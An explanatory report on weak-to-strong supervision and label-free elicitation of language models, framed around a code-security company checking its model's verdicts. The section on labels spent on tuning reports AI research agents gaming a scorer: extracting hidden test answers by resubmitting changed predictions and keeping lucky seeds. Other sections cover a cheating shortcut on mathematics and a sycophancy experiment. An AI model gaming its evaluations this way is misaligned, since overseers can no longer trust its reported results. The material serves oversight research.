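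## Using the model's own consistency in place of labels

The company has too few of the expert's verdicts to correct all the novice's mistakes, and collecting more of the novice's verdicts would add more mistakes. It could get some of its supervision from the model itself. If the model already represents the concept of an exploitable program, its verdicts should be consistent. Renaming the variables in a program shouldn't change the verdict, and the model should be able to predict one verdict from the others. Developers can train a model for this consistency with few labels or none.

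Consistency can mislead because a wrong concept can be just as consistent as the right one. For example, a model that predicts what a typical reviewer would say is also unaffected by variable names, and it can also predict one such verdict from the others.

### A term that lets the student disagree

The confidence term that Burns and colleagues used in 2023 keeps the supervisor's labels but gives the student's own opinion some weight. The quantity to minimize in training becomes

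$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x))$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability the student gives to "insecure", $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's label, and $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the student's answer moves away from the target. The effect is the same as training towards a blend of the two targets, with weight $\alpha$ on the student's.

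Suppose the novice approves a program with an overflow, so the label is 0, while the student assigns an 80% probability to the program being insecure. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student's estimate towards 0. With the added term, a threshold of 0.5 and $\alpha$ at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so the estimate hardly moves. If the student had assigned only 40%, its rounded answer would have been 0, and so would the target. The term therefore reinforces whichever answer the student already favours, even if it is wrong, and doesn't help when the student gives the correct answer a probability below the threshold.

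The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns the task from the supervisor. If it picks up one of the supervisor's mistakes during that time, the term then makes it more confident in that mistake.

The term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model supervised the largest. When the two models were close in size, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The gain seems to come mainly from the student copying fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels it was trained on.

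The threshold would be hard for the code company to set. Burns and colleagues set it so that half of each batch counted as positive, which suited their balanced datasets. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share of positives from the supervisor's predictions. But if one program in ten has a hole and the novice misses a fifth of the holes, the estimated share would be 8% instead of 10%, and the threshold would carry that undercount into training.

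EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment in 2024 with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters supervising Llama 3 8B. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence term did better than plain training on 16 of the 21, but the gain was not statistically reliable in either of two tests (p = 0.135 and 0.079), so some of the five losses must have been fairly large. This is consistent with the 2023 result, which showed little benefit for models of about this size.

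EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training set, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated both steps once. Performance didn't consistently improve. The group expects that after many rounds a student might settle on whatever rule is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the supervisor's labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high value of

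$$U(D) = w \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled examples}) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the pretrained model can guess each label $y_i$ for example $x_i$ when its prompt shows the other labeled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $w$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the labels follow a concept such as "an attacker could exploit this", the model can guess a hidden label from the others, but it can't if the labels are random. Labeling everything "true" would also be easy to predict, so the method needs $I(D)$ as well. For example, labeling both "A is more secure than B" and "B is more secure than A" as true counts as a contradiction.

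The search starts from about eight examples with random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and changes any labels that now contradict it. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may keep the change, but less often as the search goes on. By the paper's formula, it would keep a change that lowers the score by 2 about 82% of the time at the first step and 21% at the thousandth. Keeping some of these changes lets the search recover from a bad start. When all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

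The table compares pretrained Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on different labels. The reference labels are correct, except in the third row, where crowd workers supplied them.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (questions about common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
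| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The last row is closest to the company's problem because people are bad at the task. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time on a sample of the test. The model had learned to do better in pretraining, and ICM brought out that ability without teaching the model the annotators' mistakes.

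Labels as accurate as ICM's but with random mistakes gave much worse results when used in prompts. ICM's mistakes may do less harm because the model would make them anyway.

Tests on Claude models roughly show how many human labels ICM can replace. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs labeled by ICM beat one trained on 512 human labels, by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Compared with 5,000 human labels, ICM's labels did slightly better on Haiku but worse on Sonnet. On two hard test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so the human labels supplied information there that the model's consistency did not.

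Wen and colleagues also used an ICM reward model to train a chat assistant from Sonnet 4. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

ICM did no better than chance on a task the team designed to be impossible. The model had to pick the better of two poems, and the correct answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so consistency couldn't reveal the rule. For the same reason, it couldn't reveal an in-house security rule that no public text describes, though a few labeled examples might.

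### How much of the gain comes from consistency

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered (*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*). For each part, they measured how far it closed the performance gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. Examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap, so much of the improvement came just from showing the model what the task looked like.

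A simple procedure closed 83 to 100% of the gap. The model first labels a batch of examples without help. Eight of those labels go into the prompt for the next batch, and the labels from that batch go into a longer prompt. Between rounds, a program removes contradictions by keeping the answer the model is most confident about. This is much faster than ICM, which took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model.

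The team also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On the chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search finished. A developer without correct labels would not see this drop.

A more serious problem is that the consistency check for the questions about misconceptions used the correct labels. It required answers to share a label whenever they were all true or all false, so once the model recognized one obviously false answer, the check could reveal that the others were false too. These questions would otherwise have been the best evidence that the method finds the truth when people commonly believe something else.

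Adding unlabeled data helped less than adding labeled data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 points. The methods without labels gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50 to 55% accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that the model can learn something new from more correct labels, while training on its own labels can only bring out what it already knows.

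Reinforcement learning without labels shows a similar pattern. In the most common version, the model answers each problem many times and is rewarded for answers that match its own majority answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes how this makes the model give its initial majority answer more often, which helps if that answer was right and hurts if it was wrong. Rewards from all the problems reinforce a habit that affects every answer, such as a preferred value, while only the rewards from one problem reinforce knowledge specific to it. In the code company's case, "safe" would be the majority verdict on most programs, so the habit of saying "safe" could grow faster than the ability to spot overflows.

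*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that such training often succeeds early but collapses later, and that small datasets prevent the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* finds that models that start out confident never collapse. It also finds that extra data can become harmless if what the model learns on one problem carries over to others. The company therefore can't assume that unlabeled programs are safe to add just because they are free.

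### Correcting the supervisor's labels

The Claude agents in Wen and colleagues' 2026 experiment found several ways of combining weak labels with the student's own consistency. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a model eight times larger without chat training. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for methods tuned by people. The agents' work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, and they could check their progress against correct labels.

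One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is wrong and corrects its labels:

1. Before any training, the student compares the two replies in each pair several times, with differently worded prompts and with the replies in both orders. Its average preference is the first estimate of which reply is better.
2. A small statistical model estimates how often the supervisor errs on pairs of this kind. It uses four clues: the supervisor's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varies with the wording, and whether the two models agree. Nobody tells it the true error rates. It picks the ones that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable, given the student's preferences.
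3. Bayes' rule combines the student's preference with the supervisor's label, giving the label less weight where the supervisor seems unreliable.
4. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. Its new predictions help to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and correct the labels again, and the cycle runs twice.

Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better and the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right on 90% of such pairs, the corrected probability for A is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, so B is now more likely to be better. If the supervisor is right on only 60%, the probability for A is 73%. If the supervisor is only guessing, the label carries no information and the probability stays at 80%.

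Whether the method corrects the novice's mistakes on overflows would depend on the clues. The supervisor's confidence wouldn't reveal these mistakes, since the novice approves overflows confidently, but the company could add a fifth clue, whether the program contains an unchecked multiplication. The method also treats the student's preference as evidence of the truth. If that preference instead tracks what most reviewers would say, the corrections will move the labels towards common opinion.

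The agents' methods transferred unevenly. The best one did almost as well on checking mathematics as on chat. It did only half as well on checking code, but that was still twice the result of the human-tuned methods. The second reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code, and such a method can't do well where those answers aren't useful.

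The same problem probably explains the result on Claude Sonnet 4. The label-correcting method improved accuracy by 0.5 points with production training, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The team had asked the model only for an immediate choice of A or B, and letting it reason first might have given a clearer signal. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the technical account gives it a PGR of 0.78, so the test provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

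On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it used that answer and ignored the supervisor. Anthropic disqualified this as cheating. Majority voting also rewards the most common answer, which would be wrong on any problem where most of the answers share a mistake.

### When the salient concept is the wrong one

Labels can be consistent even when they follow a rule about something other than truth. For example, labels for whether a typical reviewer would flag a program need not contradict one another, and a model that has read many code reviews can predict them. A search for consistency won't favor labels for whether an attacker could exploit the program unless that concept is more salient to the model.

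In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how features unrelated to correctness affect unsupervised elicitation. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution instead usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The team thinks agreement had the largest effect because it is the most salient of the three features.

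In another test, the methods labeled statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. The labels matched political leaning when the prompt was about that, but nearly every method's labels were still closer to political leaning than to accuracy when the prompt was about factual correctness. A clearer question may therefore not be enough to change the concept that a method finds.

Learning from unlabeled examples is also difficult when security holes are rare. The team tested how well methods could distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, and scored them by how often they ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing would score 50%. When at least 99% of the unlabeled training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 75%. A classifier trained only on correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger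 scored 87% with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter version. Trusted labels from an easy, unrelated task can therefore help a capable model more than unlabeled examples of the task itself.

Combining these easy labels with the consistency methods helped in only some tests, as did averaging many label-free classifiers. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or the confidence term, so those may work better. Some of their datasets are artificial, but the team deliberately included difficulties that earlier benchmarks lacked and that the code company would face.

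The evidence on whether models favor truth over common opinion is mixed. On the blog posts, ICM found a better rule than the annotators' guesses, but that doesn't show it would reject a mistake most people make confidently. The misconception questions could have shown this, but the consistency check may have revealed some of the answers. When Canavan and colleagues added someone's opinion to the prompt, most methods followed that opinion too often.

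Developers can also try to make a concept more salient without labels. Burns and colleagues first trained their student models to predict the text of chatbot conversations, including the replies people had ranked worst, and then trained them on weak preference labels. The first step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. But some replies may have come from people or stronger models, which could have given the students extra help. The company could do the same with unlabeled code and bug reports. Code reviews would need more care, because they might also make the typical reviewer's opinion more salient.

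### What a few trusted labels can settle

Some choices need very few labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method that the agents also used, searches inside the model for a direction that gives a statement and its opposite confident, opposite scores. CCS doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". If the direction separates true from false with 80% accuracy, the end that agrees with most of five random trusted labels will be the right one 94% of the time. The agents chose the end that agreed with most of the weak labels, and the novice's verdicts would be good enough for this too, so the expert's time is better spent choosing between directions.

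If the company has two complete sets of verdicts to choose between, 50 of the expert's labels can also be enough. Suppose one set is correct and the other follows the typical reviewer, who is wrong on one program in ten. If the expert labels 50 programs chosen at random, the reviewer's set has only a 0.5% chance of matching every label. To get two such sets, the company could ask the model separately whether an attacker could exploit each program and whether a typical reviewer would flag it. If the two sets hardly differ, the method has probably found the same concept twice, and the company can't use the expert's labels to choose between them.

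It takes more labels to choose among all the sets of verdicts a model could produce, because some will fit the labels by luck. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyze a rule that balances fit against the model's prior. The rule picks the set of verdicts with the highest value of

$$\text{share of trusted labels matched} - \sqrt{\frac{2b + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

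where $N$ is the number of trusted labels, $b$ is the number of bits the pretrained model needs to describe the whole set, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Verdicts that fit together take fewer bits. The supervision that seems to come from nowhere is therefore the model's pretraining, and the method works when pretraining has made the truth easy to describe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct verdicts take 40 bits and the typical reviewer's take only 20, because the model has read so much human writing. With 50 random labels and $\delta$ at 5%, the rule selects the reviewer's verdicts, even though they disagree with about five of the labels. It selects the correct verdicts only once there are at least 312 labels. Four labels would be enough if they were all on programs where the two sets of verdicts differ. The formula is conservative, so the company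 would probably need fewer labels in practice, but the example shows how much the choice of programs matters when the wrong concept takes fewer bits than the correct one.

Trusted labels can't show which set of verdicts is right where the expert makes the same mistakes as the typical reviewer, because the labels then support the wrong set. They also can't rule out an unintended concept that agrees with the intended one on every program the expert has labeled.

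## Checking which concept the model learned

After training, the company has to find out whether the model learned "an attacker could exploit this" or "our novice would flag this". It can't use the PGR to do this, because measuring the student's ceiling takes many correct labels, and a company that had them would train on them instead.

The company can still estimate the formula's numerator, the student's lead over its supervisor, which depends only on the programs where the two disagree. Suppose the student and the novice give different verdicts on 15% of programs, and the expert labels 20 of these at random. If the student is right on 15 and the novice on 5, the student's accuracy is higher by about 0.15 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 7.5 percentage points. If the two were equally good, the student would do this well only about 2% of the time. But this comparison leaves out the programs that both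 get wrong, such as overflows the student has learned to approve.

### How large a trusted test has to be

To estimate how often the model is wrong, the company needs trusted labels on a random sample of programs that it kept out of training. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no mistakes in $n$ programs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a perfect score, which is roughly

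$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A single mistake raises the number of labels by more than half.

| Error rate to rule out | Labels needed if the model makes no mistakes | Labels needed if it makes one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Testing can therefore take far more trusted labels than training. GPT-4o-mini needed only ten to reach 92% on exam questions, but showing that a model is wrong at most 1% of the time takes about 300. Showing that it misses at most 1% of security holes takes even more. The company needs 299 insecure programs for that test, and if one program in ten is insecure, the expert has to review about 3,000 to find them.

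*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing a 313-request benchmark without a failure. Even a perfect result on 2,100 requests, the largest set the paper reviews, is consistent with a failure rate of 0.14%.

The bounds assume that the test programs are independent and resemble the code the model will review. Fifty near-copies of one program provide little more evidence than one program. The error rate of the labels also has to be lower than the bound, so an expert who is wrong on 2% of programs can't certify an error rate of 1%.

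Partial answers can extend a test to cases that no single expert knows enough to label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates accuracy by combining a few ordinary labels with judgments from experts who can only rule out an answer in their own field. Suppose each question has five options and an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the model will match the ruled-out option a quarter of the time, so if 5% of its answers match, about 20% are wrong. The method doesn't help when the only options are "safe" and "insecure", because ruling out one gives the answer. It could help if the company asks which kind of security hole a program has.

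### Testing where the rules disagree

Even a large random test may not show which concept the model learned. Suppose the model copies only one of the novice's mistakes, approving a kind of overflow that appears in 1% of programs. A random test of 50 programs has a 61% chance of containing no such overflows. A test of 300 will contain about three, so the model could score 99% while missing all of them.

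A diagnostic set avoids this by including only programs on which the plausible rules give different verdicts. The company can write down the rules it is worried about and choose programs that separate them:

| Program | Intended concept | Imitating the novice | "Looks sloppy" | "Has an unchecked multiplication" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neat, with a multiplication that can overflow | Insecure | Safe | Safe | Insecure |
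| Neat, with an unchecked multiplication of small fixed numbers | Safe | Safe | Safe | Insecure |
| Sloppy, with no hole | Safe | Safe | Insecure | Safe |
| Neat, with a password written into the code | Insecure | Insecure | Safe | Safe |

Only a model that uses the intended concept classifies all four kinds of program correctly. A model that flags everything misclassifies the programs in the second and third rows, and one that approves everything misclassifies those in the first and last.

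The company can make many of these programs itself. It can take a public program that checks a multiplication for overflow, delete the check, and run the result on an input that makes it overflow. The two versions differ in one line and should get different verdicts, and the expert only has to inspect a sample of the pairs. The set should also include some naturally occurring overflow bugs, since the model might detect that a program has been edited.

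Ten overflow programs are enough to distinguish the rules, because a model that imitates the novice perfectly would get all ten wrong. They don't show that the model is reliable, since after a perfect score it could still miss up to 26% of such overflows, at 95% confidence. The company should report this score separately from the random test score, because these programs don't measure accuracy on ordinary code.

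A diagnostic set also can't cover mistakes nobody knows about. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behavior can't guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. This is because an honest model and one that predicts its evaluators' verdicts can earn the same reward throughout training, like the two reporters in the diamond example. The theorem doesn't establish that training will produce the dishonest model. But a test that scores only answers also can't distinguish the two models on questions whose answers the testers can't check.

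### Models with a known unreliable persona

Researchers can study this problem by building models for which they know both the correct answers and the mistaken rule. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 models. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is the capital of its region, Bob says yes if it is the largest city there.

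The team then tried to read the correct answer from the models' internal activations using simple classifiers called probes. They trained each probe only on prompts with Alice's name and tested it on prompts with Bob's. A probe could fit the training data by learning either "the correct answer" or "what the model is about to output", just as the company's labels can fit both the truth and the novice's opinion. To see which one a probe had learned, the team scored it on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree.

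Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, even while the model was giving Bob's answers. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the team trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best kind ranked a true statement above a false one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The floor was 53% and the ceiling was 87%, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

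Mallen and colleagues suggest using such a probe to find vulnerabilities in code. The code company could train a probe on programs for which it has verdicts it trusts, then check whether the probe flags overflows in programs that the model approves in its output. If so, the model may have learned the right concept but be using the novice's concept to answer.

The company shouldn't expect a probe to work as well as it did here. Alice's half of the training data taught the models correct answers, so the experiment may have strengthened the knowledge that the probes found. The names also clearly mark which rule applies, and the novice's data has no such marker. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

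Later experiments make the hidden knowledge harder to find, or make the rival concept stronger. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The researchers knew the word, so they could check whether a method found it. Questioning the model and examining its internal activity both found the word in this simple case.

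Canavan and colleagues, whose experiments set truth against more salient features, also tested whether a developer could use a method's confidence to tell when it had no right answer to find. This did not work on a mix of mathematics solutions and political opinions, where the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the solutions. Canavan and colleagues warn that without correct labels, a failure like this can stay hidden until it does serious damage.

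### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests the whole process of supervision, including the people. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good performance from the model without expert help. The experts grade the result only once the non-experts are satisfied with it. The code company could run this test itself, with the novice supervising and the expert grading.

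Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help but did not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the expert graders. One task used MMLU exam questions. The other used QuALITY questions about stories of about 5,000 words and gave participants five minutes per question.

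| | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants working with the model did better than the participants or the model alone, but they couldn't always tell when they were right. When four participants' combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, only 81% of their answers to the exam questions were correct. Each task also had only five participants, and the team excluded one from each task because that person outperformed the model without help.

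A larger study found no such benefit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to it, but the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Reading the model's arguments for both options helped when its own answer was wrong, but did not raise accuracy overall.

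Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that part of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the supervisor can. A sandwiching test should therefore include the model's score without the supervisor.

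*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching to open-ended work. Non-experts guide a model as it writes software requirements, and an expert who wasn't involved in the writing evaluates them. This task is closer than multiple-choice questions to how a company would use a model. But sandwiching always needs an expert who can judge the result, so it can't directly test supervision of a model that is better than every expert.

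### Labels spent on tuning

Developers use up oversight data whenever they choose between versions of a model by checking them against correct answers, even if the model never trains on those answers. Suppose the company trains ten versions that are each right on 80% of programs and tests each on the expert's 50 verdicts. The best score will be about 88% on average, by luck. If the company reports that score as the chosen version's accuracy, it overstates the accuracy by about 8 points.

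Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development. To limit the effect of this on their results, they held out about half of the language tasks and their largest model, GPT-4, until the end. The results on these are better evidence of how the methods would perform on a new task.

The Claude agents in the 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues exploited their unlimited access to the scorer. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted the correct answers for the five test examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose. With the same method, 50 submissions would reveal all 50 of the expert's verdicts.

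Limiting submissions hardly helped unless the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. With higher limits, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. The team had not predicted any of these tricks and recommends testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. The mixed results on mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4 are therefore better evidence about the methods than the PGR of 0.97.

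Other experiments use correct answers less visibly. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each question, though accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to choose which of the model's layers to probe and which end of a direction meant "true", even for methods that otherwise need no labels. Mallen and Belrose include the labels they used to decide when to stop training in their total, which is the fairest way to report how many labels a method needs. The company should likewise count every verdict it uses to choose a prompt, a threshold or a training method, and keep some verdicts for a single final test.

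### Symptoms of the wrong concept

Some warning signs take few trusted labels or none, so the company can look for them before it uses the final test.

| Symptom | How to look for it | Harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts change with the random seed or the order of the examples | Train several times and compare verdicts on unlabeled programs | Too little training |
| The model agrees with the novice more often than the novice is right | Compare both with trusted labels | Some programs are hard for both |
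| Verdicts change when irrelevant details do | Rename variables, reorder functions or add a comment such as "reviewed and approved" | The edited programs look unlike real code |

An experiment on flattery shows how much the seed can matter. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge users' answers to addition problems. The reward partly favored agreeing with wrong answers, and the prompt described how much the evaluator liked agreement. They hoped the model would judge honestly when the prompt described a strict evaluator, a kind of prompt it never saw in training.

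Accuracy with the strict evaluator averaged 73.8% over nine runs that differed only in their random seed, compared with 51.5% for training without the descriptions. But only six of the runs learned to adapt to the evaluator, while the other three kept agreeing with users as the original model had. If a third of runs fail like this, three runs will all succeed about 30% of the time, so the company could easily miss the problem if it trains only two or three times. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the model learned the right concept, because every run may have learned the same easy but wrong rule.

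Results can also depend on how questions are worded. When Mallen and colleagues replaced their single question format with a mix of at least ten, the average share of the gap that probes recovered in one model fell from 63% to 41%. For contrast-consistent search, which learns without labels, the share fell from 67% to about zero. The company should therefore test both its probe and its model on programs and questions in several formats.
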